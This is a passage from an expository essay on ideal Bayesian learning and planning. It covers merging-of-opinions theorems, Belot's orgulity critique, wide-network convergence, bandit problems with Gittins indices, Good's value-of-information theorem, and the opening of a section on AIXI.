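The Blackwell–Dubins theorem depends on a condition called absolute continuity. One learner's opinion is absolutely continuous with respect to another's if she gives zero probability to every event the other gives zero probability. When the condition holds in both directions, *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes it as agreement about which events are possible. Ada and Ben agree in this way. Cleo doesn't agree with them, because she is certain that exactly 90% of tosses will be heads in the long run, and they both give that zero probability.

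Suppose Ada's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to Ben's, and both update on the same data. Blackwell and Dubins proved that, with probability 1 under Ada's prior, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero, even when events that depend on infinitely many tosses are included. Ben's prior is also absolutely continuous with respect to Ada's, so he is equally sure that they will agree.

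The proof follows the ratio *Zₙ* between the probabilities that Ada and Ben gave to the tosses so far. In the example, the ratio is about 16 after ten tosses and 2,150 after a thousand, and it approaches 2,500 if half the tosses continue to be heads. By Ben's probabilities, the expected value of the ratio after the next toss always equals its present value. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and a martingale that never goes below zero must settle down with probability 1. Absolute continuity ensures that, by Ada's probabilities, the limit *Z* is above zero. Once the ratio has almost stopped changing, Ada and Ben must be giving nearly the same probabilities to whatever comes next. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, derives an exact formula for their largest disagreement:

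$$d_n=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{Ben}}\big[\,|Z-Z_n|\;\big|\;x_1,\dots,x_n\big]}{2Z_n}$$

The numerator is how far Ben expects the ratio to end up from its present value, given the tosses so far. It shrinks to zero, while *Zₙ* does not. The same ratio for Cleo and Ada falls towards zero and is about 10^−220 after a thousand tosses.

The condition can also hold in only one direction. Suppose Dora is sure that the coin doesn't favour heads, and considers all chances below one half equally likely. She is certain that her predictions will merge with Ada's, because Ada doesn't rule out anything that Dora considers possible. Ada thinks there is only a 50% chance that their predictions will merge. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, Dora's prediction will settle near 50%, and the gap between their opinions about the long run will grow towards its maximum.

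The theorem is well known in agent foundations. According to the LessWrong post *Understanding the merging of opinions*, Vanessa Kosoy often cites it, and economists have used it to study players who learn about each other.

### Agreement is not the same as truth

Joseph Doob's 1949 consistency theorem is about a single learner. If the data are enough to distinguish the hypotheses, the learner's posterior concentrates around the true one, except possibly when the true hypothesis belongs to a set to which the prior gives a total probability of zero.

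Learners can agree about every future observation without finding the truth. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) gives the example of someone who has to work out from the results of coin tosses alone whether the coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Two people could come to agree completely about future tosses while one remains 90% sure that the coin is a nickel and the other 90% sure that it is a dime. Learners can also agree on a falsehood if the true chance of heads is not among the hypotheses either of them considers.

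A learner can also converge on the truth but never assign the right probability to some claims about the whole future. Ada's posterior narrows around 0.5, as Doob's theorem leads one to expect. But someone who knows that the coin is fair is certain that the share of heads will tend to exactly one half, while Ada gives this a probability of zero after any number of tosses, because her prior spreads probability over a continuous range and gives none to any single value.

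For the same reason, as QuantEcon notes, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply to the coin in the table. Ada and Ben both gave zero probability to a long-run share of heads of exactly one half, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence in that case. Their beliefs still converge because, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, enough data brings both posteriors close to the same narrow bell curve around the observed share of heads.

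*Compatible Measures and Merging* defines a weaker kind of merging that covers only near-future events, and shows that it often occurs without absolute continuity. For example, Ada's forecasts of the next toss approach those of the person who knows that the coin is fair. This weaker merging is usually more useful for a theory of agents, because most agents care more about the next few observations than about the infinite future.

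### How long agreement takes

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. A learner with a prior of Beta(2000,200) starts with the same prediction as Ben, but after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses she still puts the chance of heads at 78%, the figure Ben reached after ten tosses. Multiplying both numbers in the prior by a large enough factor can delay agreement for any length of time while still meeting the theorem's condition.

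Opinions about the long run also merge much more slowly than predictions of the next toss. After a thousand tosses, Ada's and Ben's predictions of the next toss differ by less than one percentage point. But Ada gives about a 40% chance that the long-run share of heads is above 50.4%, and Ben gives about 62%. They would need around half a million tosses to bring their largest disagreement about the long-run share below one point.

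QuantEcon simulated two learners with opposite priors, Beta(1,8) and Beta(8,1). In 80 simulated sequences, with each coin's bias drawn at random from the first prior, their largest disagreement still averaged 30 points after 2,000 tosses. The learners were slowest to agree on coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, because the learner who expected mostly heads had given such coins almost no probability.

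New evidence can increase disagreement at first. Suppose a detective considers five suspects equally likely. Her colleague has ruled out suspect 1, gives suspects 2, 3 and 4 a 20% chance each, and gives suspect 5 a 40% chance. Their probabilities differ by at most 20 percentage points on any question about who did it. The first clue will show whether the culprit is among suspects 1 and 2 or among the other three. If the culprit is among suspects 1 and 2, the colleague becomes certain it is suspect 2 while the detective is split evenly between them, so their largest difference is 50 points. If the culprit is among the other three, their largest difference is about 17 points. By the detective's probabilities, the expected disagreement after the first clue is therefore 30 points, up from 20. A second clue that identifies the culprit would end the disagreement.

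For Altair's proposal, this means a theorist can ignore differences between priors only if the agents have enough data. To guarantee a loss below 1% of the maximum, the simulation lemma allows a total model error of about 0.0011 at a discount factor of 0.9, and about 0.0001 at 0.99. If a coin like this one decided what happened after some action, Ada's and Ben's models would differ by less than 0.0011 after about 16,000 tosses, and by less than 0.0001 after about 180,000.

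### Posteriors that settle on the wrong answer

When a process has finitely many outcomes, a learner can avoid errors like Dora's by spreading her prior widely enough. David Freedman proved in 1963 that, for such processes, the posterior converges to the true chances if and only if they are in the prior's support. This means that the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the true chances, however small. Ada's and Ben's priors both meet this condition for every coin.

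With infinitely many outcomes, a wide prior no longer guarantees that a learner will converge on the truth. As Belot explains, Freedman showed that for any true hypothesis and any false one, some prior has the truth in its support but leads to a posterior that concentrates on the false hypothesis.

For example, imagine a machine that prints 1 with a chance of one half, 2 with a chance of one quarter, 3 with a chance of one eighth, and so on. A learner's first hypothesis is that the chances start at one third and fall by only a third each time. Her other hypotheses have the right pattern but add a cap, so that the machine never prints a number above *k*. A high enough cap brings the chances arbitrarily close to the truth, so the truth is in the support of her prior. But suppose she gives the hypothesis with cap *k* a prior of only e^(−4^*k*), and gives the rest to her first hypothesis.

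After a thousand numbers, the machine has typically printed one as high as 10, which eliminates every hypothesis with a lower cap. The data favour the remaining capped hypotheses over the wrong one by a factor of about e^118, but the best of them started with a prior of about e^(−1,000,000). More data make the problem worse, because each new record high eliminates the best surviving hypothesis and leaves only ones with far smaller priors. So the learner becomes certain of the wrong chances. This is consistent with Doob's theorem, because she gave the exact truth a probability of zero.

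In 1986 Persi Diaconis and Freedman found failures in a problem much closer to ordinary statistics. Someone measures a fixed quantity many times with an instrument whose pattern of errors is unknown. She needs one prior for the quantity and another for the error distribution, which no finite list of numbers can describe. Diaconis and Freedman used the Dirichlet process, a standard prior over distributions, for the error distribution. With this prior, the posterior for the quantity can fail to converge to the true value, even though that value is in the prior's support.

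Freedman proved in 1965 that such failures are common in one sense. For processes with infinitely many outcomes, most priors converge to the truth for only a negligible set of true hypotheses. The next example explains the topological meaning of "most" and "negligible" here. But there are good priors for these problems, and statisticians know conditions that guarantee convergence. The prior above fails because its weights fall too fast. A mixture that gives the exact truth any positive weight avoids this failure, and Solomonoff's mixture gives positive weight to every computable distribution. So "a wide prior" is too vague an assumption for a theory of ideal agents once the hypotheses are rich enough.

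### Belot's charge of arrogance

The convergence theorems hold with probability 1 under the learner's own prior. Critics such as Clark Glymour and John Earman therefore pointed out that the theorems show only that a Bayesian expects to find the truth, not that she will. The philosopher Gordon Belot considers this confidence itself a defect. In his view, a Bayesian has to be certain of success even on problems where failure is the typical result.

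Suppose Ada watches a sequence of 0s and 1s and wants to know whether it will eventually consist only of 0s. She gives a 50% chance that the bits are fair coin tosses forever, and a 50% chance that the tosses stop at some point and only 0s follow. She considers each possible stopping point half as likely as the one before. The first ten bits look random and end in a 1. If eleven 0s come next, she becomes 57% confident that only 0s will follow. A single 1 then cuts her confidence to about one in four million, but another 23 zeros bring it back to 57%. If this pattern continues forever, she will never settle on an answer.

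Ada is certain that it won't continue. If the bits are coin tosses, a run of eleven 0s at that point has a chance of one in 2,048, the next run about one in eight million, and later ones are rarer still. The chances add up to a finite total, so she gives infinitely many such runs a probability of zero.

Belot instead uses topology to measure how common the bad sequences are. This measure can be defined by a game in which two players write a sequence together, taking turns to add as many bits as they like. A set of sequences is typical if the player who goes second can always make the finished sequence belong to it. The second player can make the sequence bad by adding, on each turn, enough 0s to persuade Ada and then a 1. The bad sequences are therefore typical, even though Ada gives them a total probability of zero.

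Belot proves this for questions that no finite amount of data can settle, such as whether a sequence is periodic. The proof covers every learner who is open-minded about such a question, meaning that further data could always change which answer she thinks is more likely. A learner who isn't open-minded also fails on infinitely many sequences. Adjusting the prior doesn't help much, since changes that fix some failures create others.

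Ordinary forecasts have the same weakness. If a forecaster gives a chance of snow every day and the weather always does whatever she thought less likely, she will be badly wrong both on days when she forecast snow and on days when she didn't. Belot shows that typical sequences contain enough long stretches of such weather to prevent any Bayesian's forecasts from matching the frequencies in the long run, even though every Bayesian is certain that her own forecasts will match them.

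Belot doesn't blame Bayesians for failing, since every other method faces similar failures. He objects that they aren't allowed to admit they might fail. His argument doesn't offer a better way to learn, but it weakens the case for leaving learning out on the grounds that everyone eventually finds the truth, because only the learner's own prior supports that claim.

### How Bayesians have replied

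One reply is to give up countable additivity. This rule says that if possibilities on an infinite list are mutually exclusive, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, points out that Bayesians who reject the rule can be less than certain that they will converge to the truth. Bruno de Finetti had rejected it for a different reason, based on a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. Each ticket must have a probability of zero, so the probabilities add up to zero, even though some ticket is sure to win.

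Jessi Cisewski and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, instead attacked the use of topology. They read Belot as requiring learners to take typical sets seriously, and showed that this requirement has unacceptable results, such as forbidding anyone to treat a coin as fair. Someone who treats a coin as fair is certain that the share of heads will tend to one half, but the sequences in which it does are not typical, because the second player in the game can keep adding heads until the share reaches 90%.

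Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, answer that Belot's argument only requires modesty to be permissible. They also extend Elga's reply. For any ordinary prior, they construct one without countable additivity that assigns the same probabilities as the original to questions about finitely many observations, but assigns probability 1 to every typical set. A learner with this new prior can therefore admit to all of her typical failures.

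This kind of modesty has a drawback. If Nielsen and Stewart's construction starts from a fair coin, the learner will predict any finite number of tosses as everyone else does. She will be almost sure that the share of heads in the next million tosses will be close to one half, but she must also be certain that the share will never settle there. *Deceptive credences* (2021) makes a related criticism, arguing that both Elga's proposal and Nielsen and Stewart's allow a learner's probabilities to converge to certainty in a false hypothesis, so she can't tell whether she is becoming sure of a truth or a falsehood.

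Simon Huttegger also doubts that topology should guide probabilities, but he agrees that something is wrong with treating all infinite hypotheses alike. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger 2022) keeps the usual rules and adds infinitely large and infinitely small numbers to separate infinite hypotheses that finite evidence can approximate from those it can't. For some of the hypotheses it can't approximate, the learner gives failure a positive probability that is not infinitely small.

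The extent of the problem depends on the question the learner is trying to answer. *Pride and Probability* (2024) identifies several classes of learning problem for which convergence to the truth is topologically typical, and shows that every sufficiently complex class contains learning problems for which it is not typical.

Belot's argument seems most worrying when something in the environment behaves like the second player, who knows the learner's prior and tries to defeat her. Most coins and weather systems don't behave this way. Nielsen and Stewart defend the coherence of Belot's argument, but they note that nobody has explained when and why confidence should follow topological typicality. Until someone does, a Bayesian has little reason to consider the bad sequences likely just because they are topologically typical.

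### Neural networks that reach a global optimum

The machine-learning results that Dovetail also counts as ideal learning concern a different kind of success. A neural network computes its predictions using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples fastest. Gradient descent might get stuck at a setting where every small change increases the error, even though a distant setting would have a lower error. The global optimum is the setting with the lowest error.

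In 2018 several groups proved that gradient descent reaches the global optimum in very wide networks, which have a huge number of units in each layer. Let *rᵢ* be the network's prediction for training example *i* minus the correct answer, and let the training error be half the sum of the squares of these differences. If the steps are very small, the differences change over time according to

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-K\,r$$

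Entry (*i*, *j*) of the matrix *K* measures how much changing the weights to alter the prediction for example *i* also alters the prediction for example *j*. If the smallest eigenvalue of *K* stays above some positive number λ, the sum of squared differences shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2λ*t*), so the training error goes to zero.

Width matters because it keeps *K* nearly constant. In *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that as a network becomes infinitely wide, each weight needs to move less and less to fit the data, and *K* stops changing during training. In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018), Simon Du, Xiyu Zhai and colleagues proved convergence for finite networks with one hidden layer. They assumed that the starting weights were random, the steps were small, and no two training inputs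 were multiples of each other. The width they required grew with the sixth power of the number of examples, which for a thousand examples is 10^18 units before other factors are included. Later proofs reduced this requirement.

A network with no training error can still be a bad world model. Suppose a very wide network receives the time and temperature at each of Ada's thousand tosses and learns to output 1 for heads and 0 for tails. At the global optimum it reproduces all thousand results, so its squared error is zero. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25, but she has the correct model. If the network is just as confident about new tosses, its average squared error on them will be 0.5, twice hers.

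Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues (2016) found something similar in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They gave the training images random labels, and standard networks still learned to reproduce them perfectly, though the labels contained nothing that could help with new images. Networks trained on real labels often predict well on new examples, but the convergence theorems can't explain this because they apply equally to random labels.

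Training need not erase the effect of a network's starting weights either. In the infinitely wide case, a trained network's prediction for a new input is its initial prediction plus a correction based on the training examples that are similar under *K*. If no training example is similar to the new input, training leaves the initial prediction unchanged. Two networks with different starting weights can therefore both reach the global optimum and still give different predictions for inputs unlike the training data, and more training on the same examples won't remove the difference.

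Ada and Ben had an easier task because their beliefs didn't affect the evidence they got from the coin. When an agent chooses its actions, it partly determines what it observes, so two agents with different priors may never make the observations that would bring them to agree.

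## A choice between two slot machines, where the best policy may stop learning

Some agents learn equally well whatever they do. In one such case, which control engineers have studied since around 1960, a designer can build the part that learns separately from the part that acts. A gambler choosing between two slot machines can't separate learning from acting, because she learns about a machine only by playing it. Even if she follows the best policy, she may give up on the better machine and never find out that it was better.

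### Steering a ferry in fog

A pilot tries to keep a ferry on a straight line across a bay in fog. Each minute she shifts it sideways by *u* metres, and a gust moves it by a further random amount. An instrument then measures the ferry's distance from the line, with some error. The gusts have a variance of 1 and the instrument errors a variance of 2, and both are Gaussian (bell-shaped). The pilot knows all of this. Her penalty each minute is the square of the ferry's distance from the line plus six times the square of her shift.

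Engineers call this a linear–quadratic–Gaussian problem. According to the separation principle, she can solve it in two independent parts, estimation and steering. A Kalman filter estimates the ferry's position by predicting where the last shift should have left it, then moving that prediction towards the new reading (halfway, with these variances). She then steers as if the estimate were exact, which is known as certainty equivalence. On a long crossing, this means cancelling a third of the estimated distance each minute. If she thinks the ferry is 6 metres to the right, she shifts it 2 metres to the left and expects it to be at 4. If the instrument then reads 10, her new estimate is 7. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) includes a theorem that, for a problem of fixed length, this combination of filter and steering rule is the only policy that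 minimizes the expected cost.

Her steering doesn't affect how accurate her estimates are, because a 2-metre shift moves the ferry and its predicted position by the same amount. If her present error is *e*, the next gust is *w* and the next instrument error is *v*, her error a minute later is

$$e'=\frac{e+w-v}{2}$$

The shift *u* doesn't appear. The variance of her error settles at 1 whatever she does. Her average cost is 4 per minute, compared with 3 if she could see the position, and she can't reduce the difference by steering differently.

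The proof is harder when the pilot steers continuously. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) points out that much of the early literature assumed that control doesn't affect the accuracy of the estimates. A complicated steering rule makes the observations non-Gaussian, so a proof has to show that such a rule doesn't yield extra information. This problem doesn't arise when the pilot steers in separate time steps.

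Squared costs matter too. If the cost weren't squared, say because there were rocks to the right of the line, a pilot unsure of her position should keep further left than one who could see, so she couldn't treat her estimate as exact. And if she didn't know how strongly the ferry responds to the rudder, she could find out only by using it. Engineers say control then has a dual effect, because it changes both the state and the agent's future uncertainty. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) cites a result that, for systems controlled over a noisy channel, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if there is no dual effect.

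### A safe machine and a risky one

Playing a slot machine can both earn money and reveal how often the machine pays. Suppose a gambler plays one of two machines each day. The safe machine always pays 0.5. The risky machine pays either 1 or nothing. She thinks it is equally likely to be a good machine, which pays with probability 0.7, or a bad one, which pays with probability 0.3. Her discount factor is 0.9, so playing the safe machine forever is worth 5. Playing the risky machine forever is worth 7 if it is good and 3 if it is bad, so its expected value is also 5.

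She can do better by trying the risky machine and leaving if it does badly. Each win multiplies the odds that it is good by 7/3, and each loss multiplies them by 3/7, so her opinion depends only on the difference between her wins and losses. She gives the machine a 30% chance of being good when she is one loss behind, and 15.5% when she is two behind. She learns nothing from the safe machine, so once she prefers it, she always will. Her best policy is therefore to play the risky machine until she is some number *k* of losses behind, and then switch to the safe one permanently.

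To find the best *k*, let *f* be the average discount on a payment due when she first falls one loss behind, counting it as zero if that never happens. On a good machine she loses the first play with probability 0.3 and is immediately one behind. If she wins, she has to fall back two steps, each of which contributes a factor of *f*:

$$f=0.9\,(0.3+0.7f^2)$$

This gives *f* = 0.345. For a bad machine, with 0.3 and 0.7 exchanged, *f* is 0.805. The discount on falling *k* losses behind is *fᵏ*, so she spends a share 1−*fᵏ* of her discounted future on the risky machine. All her future plays together are worth 10 plays today. A good machine pays 0.2 per play more than the safe one, and a bad machine 0.2 less, so her expected gain over playing safe is

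$$\tfrac12\cdot 2\,(1-0.345^k)-\tfrac12\cdot 2\,(1-0.805^k)=0.805^k-0.345^k$$

The same reasoning, without the discount, gives the chance *h* that she ever falls one loss behind on a good machine. It satisfies *h* = 0.3 + 0.7*h*², so *h* is 3/7, and the chance that she ever falls *k* losses behind is (3/7)ᵏ.

| She leaves when this many losses behind | Expected total | Chance of leaving a good machine |
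|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.46 | 43% |
| 2 | 5.53 | 18% |
| 3 | 5.48 | 8% |
| 4 | 5.41 | 3% |
| Never | 5.00 | 0% |

She should leave at two. To check this, suppose she gives the machine a chance *p* of being good and considers playing until she is one further loss behind. She expects to gain 2 × 0.655 × *p* from the chance that it is good and to lose 2 × 0.195 × (1−*p*) from the chance that it is bad. These are equal when *p* is about 0.23, so she should continue at 30% and stop at 15.5%.

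A player who ignores the value of information looks only at the next payment. When he is one loss behind, the risky machine pays 0.42 on average, so he switches to the safe one. If he breaks ties in favour of the risky machine, he follows the first row of the table and leaves a good machine 43% of the time. If he breaks ties in favour of the safe machine, he never tries the risky one.

John Gittins showed in the 1970s how to extend this kind of solution to many machines. A machine's Gittins index is the guaranteed payment per play that a player would find as attractive as the machine, given that she can stop playing it whenever she likes. The new risky machine pays only 0.5 on average, but its index is 0.61 because it might turn out to be good. The index falls to 0.54 when she is one loss behind and to 0.45, below the safe machine's 0.5, when she is two behind. Gittins proved that a player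 with any number of independent machines should always choose the one with the highest index, as long as a machine changes only when she plays it and her discount factor is constant. She can therefore assess each machine on its own.

### Agents that rationally never learn the truth

The best policy therefore has an 18% chance of abandoning a good machine forever. The gambler's beliefs are still well calibrated when this happens, because 15.5% of all players who leave at two losses behind are leaving a good machine, which is exactly the chance they give it. A player who insisted on eventually learning whether the risky machine is good would have to keep playing it, and her expected total would be 5, no better than if she had never tried it.

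In economics the question goes back to *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974), in which Rothschild asked whether a seller who sets prices optimally must eventually learn what her customers are willing to pay. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), Rothschild found that she may never learn this if she has a finite set of prices to choose from, and Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that the same can happen when she can choose any price in a range.

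Harrison and colleagues give an example in which learning stops. A seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. At a price *x*, the chance of a sale is 1.4−0.9*x* on the first curve and 0.8−0.3*x* on the second, so the best price is about 0.78 on the first and 1.33 on the second. Suppose she gives the second curve a probability of two thirds and sets the price that maximizes her expected revenue from the next customer. That price is 1. But at a price of 1 both curves give a 50% chance of a sale, so neither a sale nor a refusal changes her opinion, and she charges 1 forever. She loses 8% of the revenue she could have had if the first curve is correct and 6% if the second is, even though she considered both curves from the start.

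This seller is short-sighted, but McLennan's seller can get stuck even with the best possible policy. In *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, Easley and Kiefer (1988) found that an optimal agent's beliefs settle under general conditions, though not always on the truth, and that complete learning is optimal in some problems and incomplete learning in others. According to *Optimal Learning by Experimentation* (Aghion, Bolton and colleagues, 1991), whether the agent ends up with the highest possible payoff depends largely on local features of the payoff function, such as its smoothness. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) extends Rothschild's result to a more general class of slot-machine problems with discounting.

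How much of the truth an ideal agent finds depends on how much it discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gambler should wait until she is four losses behind before leaving a machine, and she leaves a good one only 3.4% of the time. With 0.999, she should wait until she is seven behind, and the chance falls to about 0.3%. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites a 1981 proof by Kelly that the Gittins rule leads to complete learning without discounting. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) analyses a choice between a safe and a risky option in continuous time. In that model, the agent learns the truth in the limit if and only if it spends an infinite amount of time on the risky option, again under certain conditions.

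"Best" here means best on average under the gambler's prior. If the risky machine is good, a player who never leaves it expects 7, while the optimal player expects 6.76. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* lists it as a myth that the Bayesian design achieves the most successes in every situation.

Harrison and colleagues also found that near-optimal behaviour can be easy to achieve. They modified the short-sighted pricing policy in two ways to avoid uninformative prices. For each variant, they proved that the total expected loss, compared with a seller who knows the true curve, stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive. Both variants did so well in simulations that Harrison and colleagues saw no practical point in looking for the exact optimum. The gambler's table supports this, since she loses only 0.07 out of 5.53 by ignoring the value of information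 altogether.

### Good's theorem on free information

If someone offered to tell the gambler for free whether the risky machine is good, she should accept. Her expected total would rise from 5.53 to 6, the average of 7 and 5. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good answered with a short proof that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note in the 1920s.

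The example of the courier's sign makes the proof easy to follow. Each entry in this table is the probability that the sign points a given way and that the bridge she takes is open.

| | Sign points north | Sign points south |
|---|---|---|
| She goes north | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| She goes south | 0.02 | 0.18 |

If she ignores the sign, she has to choose one row and add its entries, and the better row gives 0.80. If she reads the sign, she can choose the larger entry in each column, which gives 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.90. Picking the best entry column by column can never give less than picking one row for all the columns. In general, if *k* ranges over hypotheses, *o* over observations and *a* over actions,

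$$\sum_o\max_a\sum_k P(k)P(o|k)U(a,k)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_o\sum_k P(k)P(o|k)U(a,k)$$

The two sides are equal only if the same action is best after every observation. A sign that was right only seven days in ten would not help the courier, because she would go north whatever it showed.

The conclusion is false without its assumptions, as the blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* points out. Skyrms lists several of these assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*, including that looking must not change the thing the agent cares about. He gives the example of a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. The agent must also be certain that she will update correctly and then choose the best action. A prisoner who is about to receive a mind-altering parasite can't be certain of that. The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act partly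 for what it would be evidence of. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds a case that the economist Jack Hirshleifer described in 1971, in which information does harm because of how other people respond to it.

Some agents represent their uncertainty by a set of probabilities and judge each option by its lowest expected value across the set. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that free information can hurt such an agent if she has to act on it, but not if she can choose in advance to ignore it.

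Good's theorem assumes little about how the agent learns. Paul Graves extended it to uncertain evidence of the kind Jeffrey described. Skyrms then showed that it holds for any learning process the agent trusts beforehand, in the sense of the Reflection Principle. These results are some of the best support for Altair's expectation that theorems about agents won't depend on how the agents learn.

The gambler has to pay for most of her information, and the theorem doesn't cover that. When she is one loss behind, playing the risky machine again costs her 0.08 in immediate pay compared with the safe one, but what she may learn is worth 0.20. When she is two losses behind, the cost is 0.14 and the information is worth only 0.04, so she switches to the safe machine. Even then, she should pay up to 0.31 to be told whether the risky machine is good.

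### How learning becomes planning

The gambler's problem seems to differ from planning in a known environment, because she doesn't know what the risky machine's chances are. But she does know how her own opinion will change after a win or a loss, and how likely she thinks each result is. She can therefore treat her opinion as part of the state of the world. If *p* is her probability that the machine is good, she expects it to pay with a chance of *m* = 0.3 + 0.4*p*. A win takes her to *p*⁺ = 0.7*p*/*m*, and a loss takes her to *p*⁻ = 0.3*p*/(1−*m*). The Bellman equation for her problem is then

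$$V(p)=\max\Big\{0.5+0.9\,V(p),\;\; m+0.9\big[m\,V(p^+)+(1-m)\,V(p^-)\big]\Big\}$$

She knows every number in it before she starts. An opinion used in this way is a belief state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* notes that a belief state can replace the whole history of observations when an agent sees only part of its environment. The pilot needed only the centre of her belief state to steer well, but the gambler needs to know how far hers might move.

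The chances *m* and 1−*m* are the mixture's predictions. So the gambler's best policy for an unknown machine is the best policy for a single known environment that pays with the mixture's probabilities.

It follows that she could do all her thinking before she starts. Suppose an agent has fixed its first action and is choosing what to do after each possible observation *o*. Let *wₖ* be the prior of environment *k*, *Pₖ*(*o*) the chance of *o* in that environment, *M*(*o*) the mixture's chance of *o*, and *Uₖ*(π,*o*) the expected utility of following instructions π after *o* in environment *k*. The value of a complete plan, which has separate instructions π*ₒ* for each observation, is

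$$\sum_o\sum_k w_kP_k(o)\,U_k(\pi_o,o)=\sum_o M(o)\sum_k\frac{w_kP_k(o)}{M(o)}\,U_k(\pi_o,o)$$

The fraction on the right is the posterior given by Bayes' rule. Each observation has its own term in the sum, so the agent can choose the instructions for each one separately. Multiplying a term by *M*(*o*) doesn't change which instructions make it largest. The best instructions to choose in advance for *o* are therefore the ones the agent would choose after seeing *o* and updating. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The two methods can differ only for observations with a prior probability of zero, for which an advance plan could contain anything.

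In the courier's table, updating doesn't change the choice. If the sign points south, a courier who plans in advance compares 0.08 with 0.18. One who updates compares the same numbers after multiplying both by the same factor, so both couriers go south. The argument assumes that what an agent would do after one observation doesn't affect what happens after another. This assumption can fail if, for example, someone predicts the agent's choices.

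### Whether a theory of learning is still needed

On one reading, this result vindicates Altair's proposal. If the gambler's world model is the mixture, she will explore exactly as much as she should once a theory specifies her model, her values and a way of planning. She needs no extra rule about when to experiment, because the plan with the highest expected utility already includes the right experiments. She doesn't even need to update, since she would do just as well by following a card with the instruction "leave when two losses behind". If so, an ideal agent could finish all its learning calculations before its first observation.

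But the gambler's model, like those of the two couriers with equal estimates, must also specify how her predictions change with new evidence, because this affects how much a machine is worth to her. Suppose we replace the risky machine with one that she knows pays 1 exactly half the time. Her prediction for the next play is still 50%, but the new machine is worth 5 to her, while the old one was worth 5.53. The models differ only in how the result of one play affects her prediction for the next. After a loss, her prediction falls to 42% for the old machine but stays at 50% for the new one. The simulation lemma therefore covers the gambler only if the state includes her belief, and the model must then be accurate about how that belief changes.

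An agent that treats learning as planning still depends on its prior, and here a bad prior can have permanent effects. Suppose one player starts by giving the risky machine a 30% chance of being good, and another gives it 20%. They predict similar chances of a payout on the first play, 42% and 38%. But the first player tries the machine, and if it is good, she has a better than even chance of staying with it forever. The second player's 20% is below the 23% threshold for trying the machine, so he never plays it and never gets evidence that could correct his prior.

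The conversion therefore removes the need for a separate learning procedure, but it builds a theory of learning into the model and its prior. The resulting problem can also be hard to solve. With two hypotheses and two machines, the belief state is a single number and the solution is short, but Harrison and colleagues described the seller's problem, with only two possible demand curves, as still unsolved in 2010. The argument still defines the best policy for a much longer list of environments, including every one that a computer program could describe.

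## AIXI, which plans with Solomonoff's predictor

In 2000, Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an agent that predicts with a version of Solomonoff's mixture and plans its actions to collect as much reward as it can. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions almost perfectly, but with an unlucky prior it can overlook much better actions forever.

### From a known environment to an unknown one

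Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, starts with an agent that knows its environment. In each cycle *k* the agent takes an action *aₖ*, then receives an observation *oₖ* and a reward *rₖ*. The environment μ gives the probability of any series of observations and rewards, given the actions. If the agent lives for *m* cycles, its best action in cycle *k* is

$$\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\;\mu(o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m\,|\,a_1\dots a_m)$$

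This is ordinary planning, except that the whole history takes the place of the state. To get AIXI, Hutter replaces μ with a universal mixture *M* whose programs read the agent's actions as input:

$$M(o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m\,|\,a_1\dots a_m)=\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

As before, *U* is a universal machine and ℓ(*q*) is the length of program *q*. The formula for the action, with *M* in place of μ, works as follows from right to left.

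1. *M* adds up the weights of all the programs that would have produced the history so far and would go on to produce a particular future. Programs that contradict the past contribute nothing, and AIXI needs no other updating.
2. The bracket is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
3. Each sum averages over what the agent might receive next, and each "max" assumes that it will then take the best action available. They alternate because the agent sees the result of one action before it chooses another.
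4. The "arg max" picks the action with the highest total.

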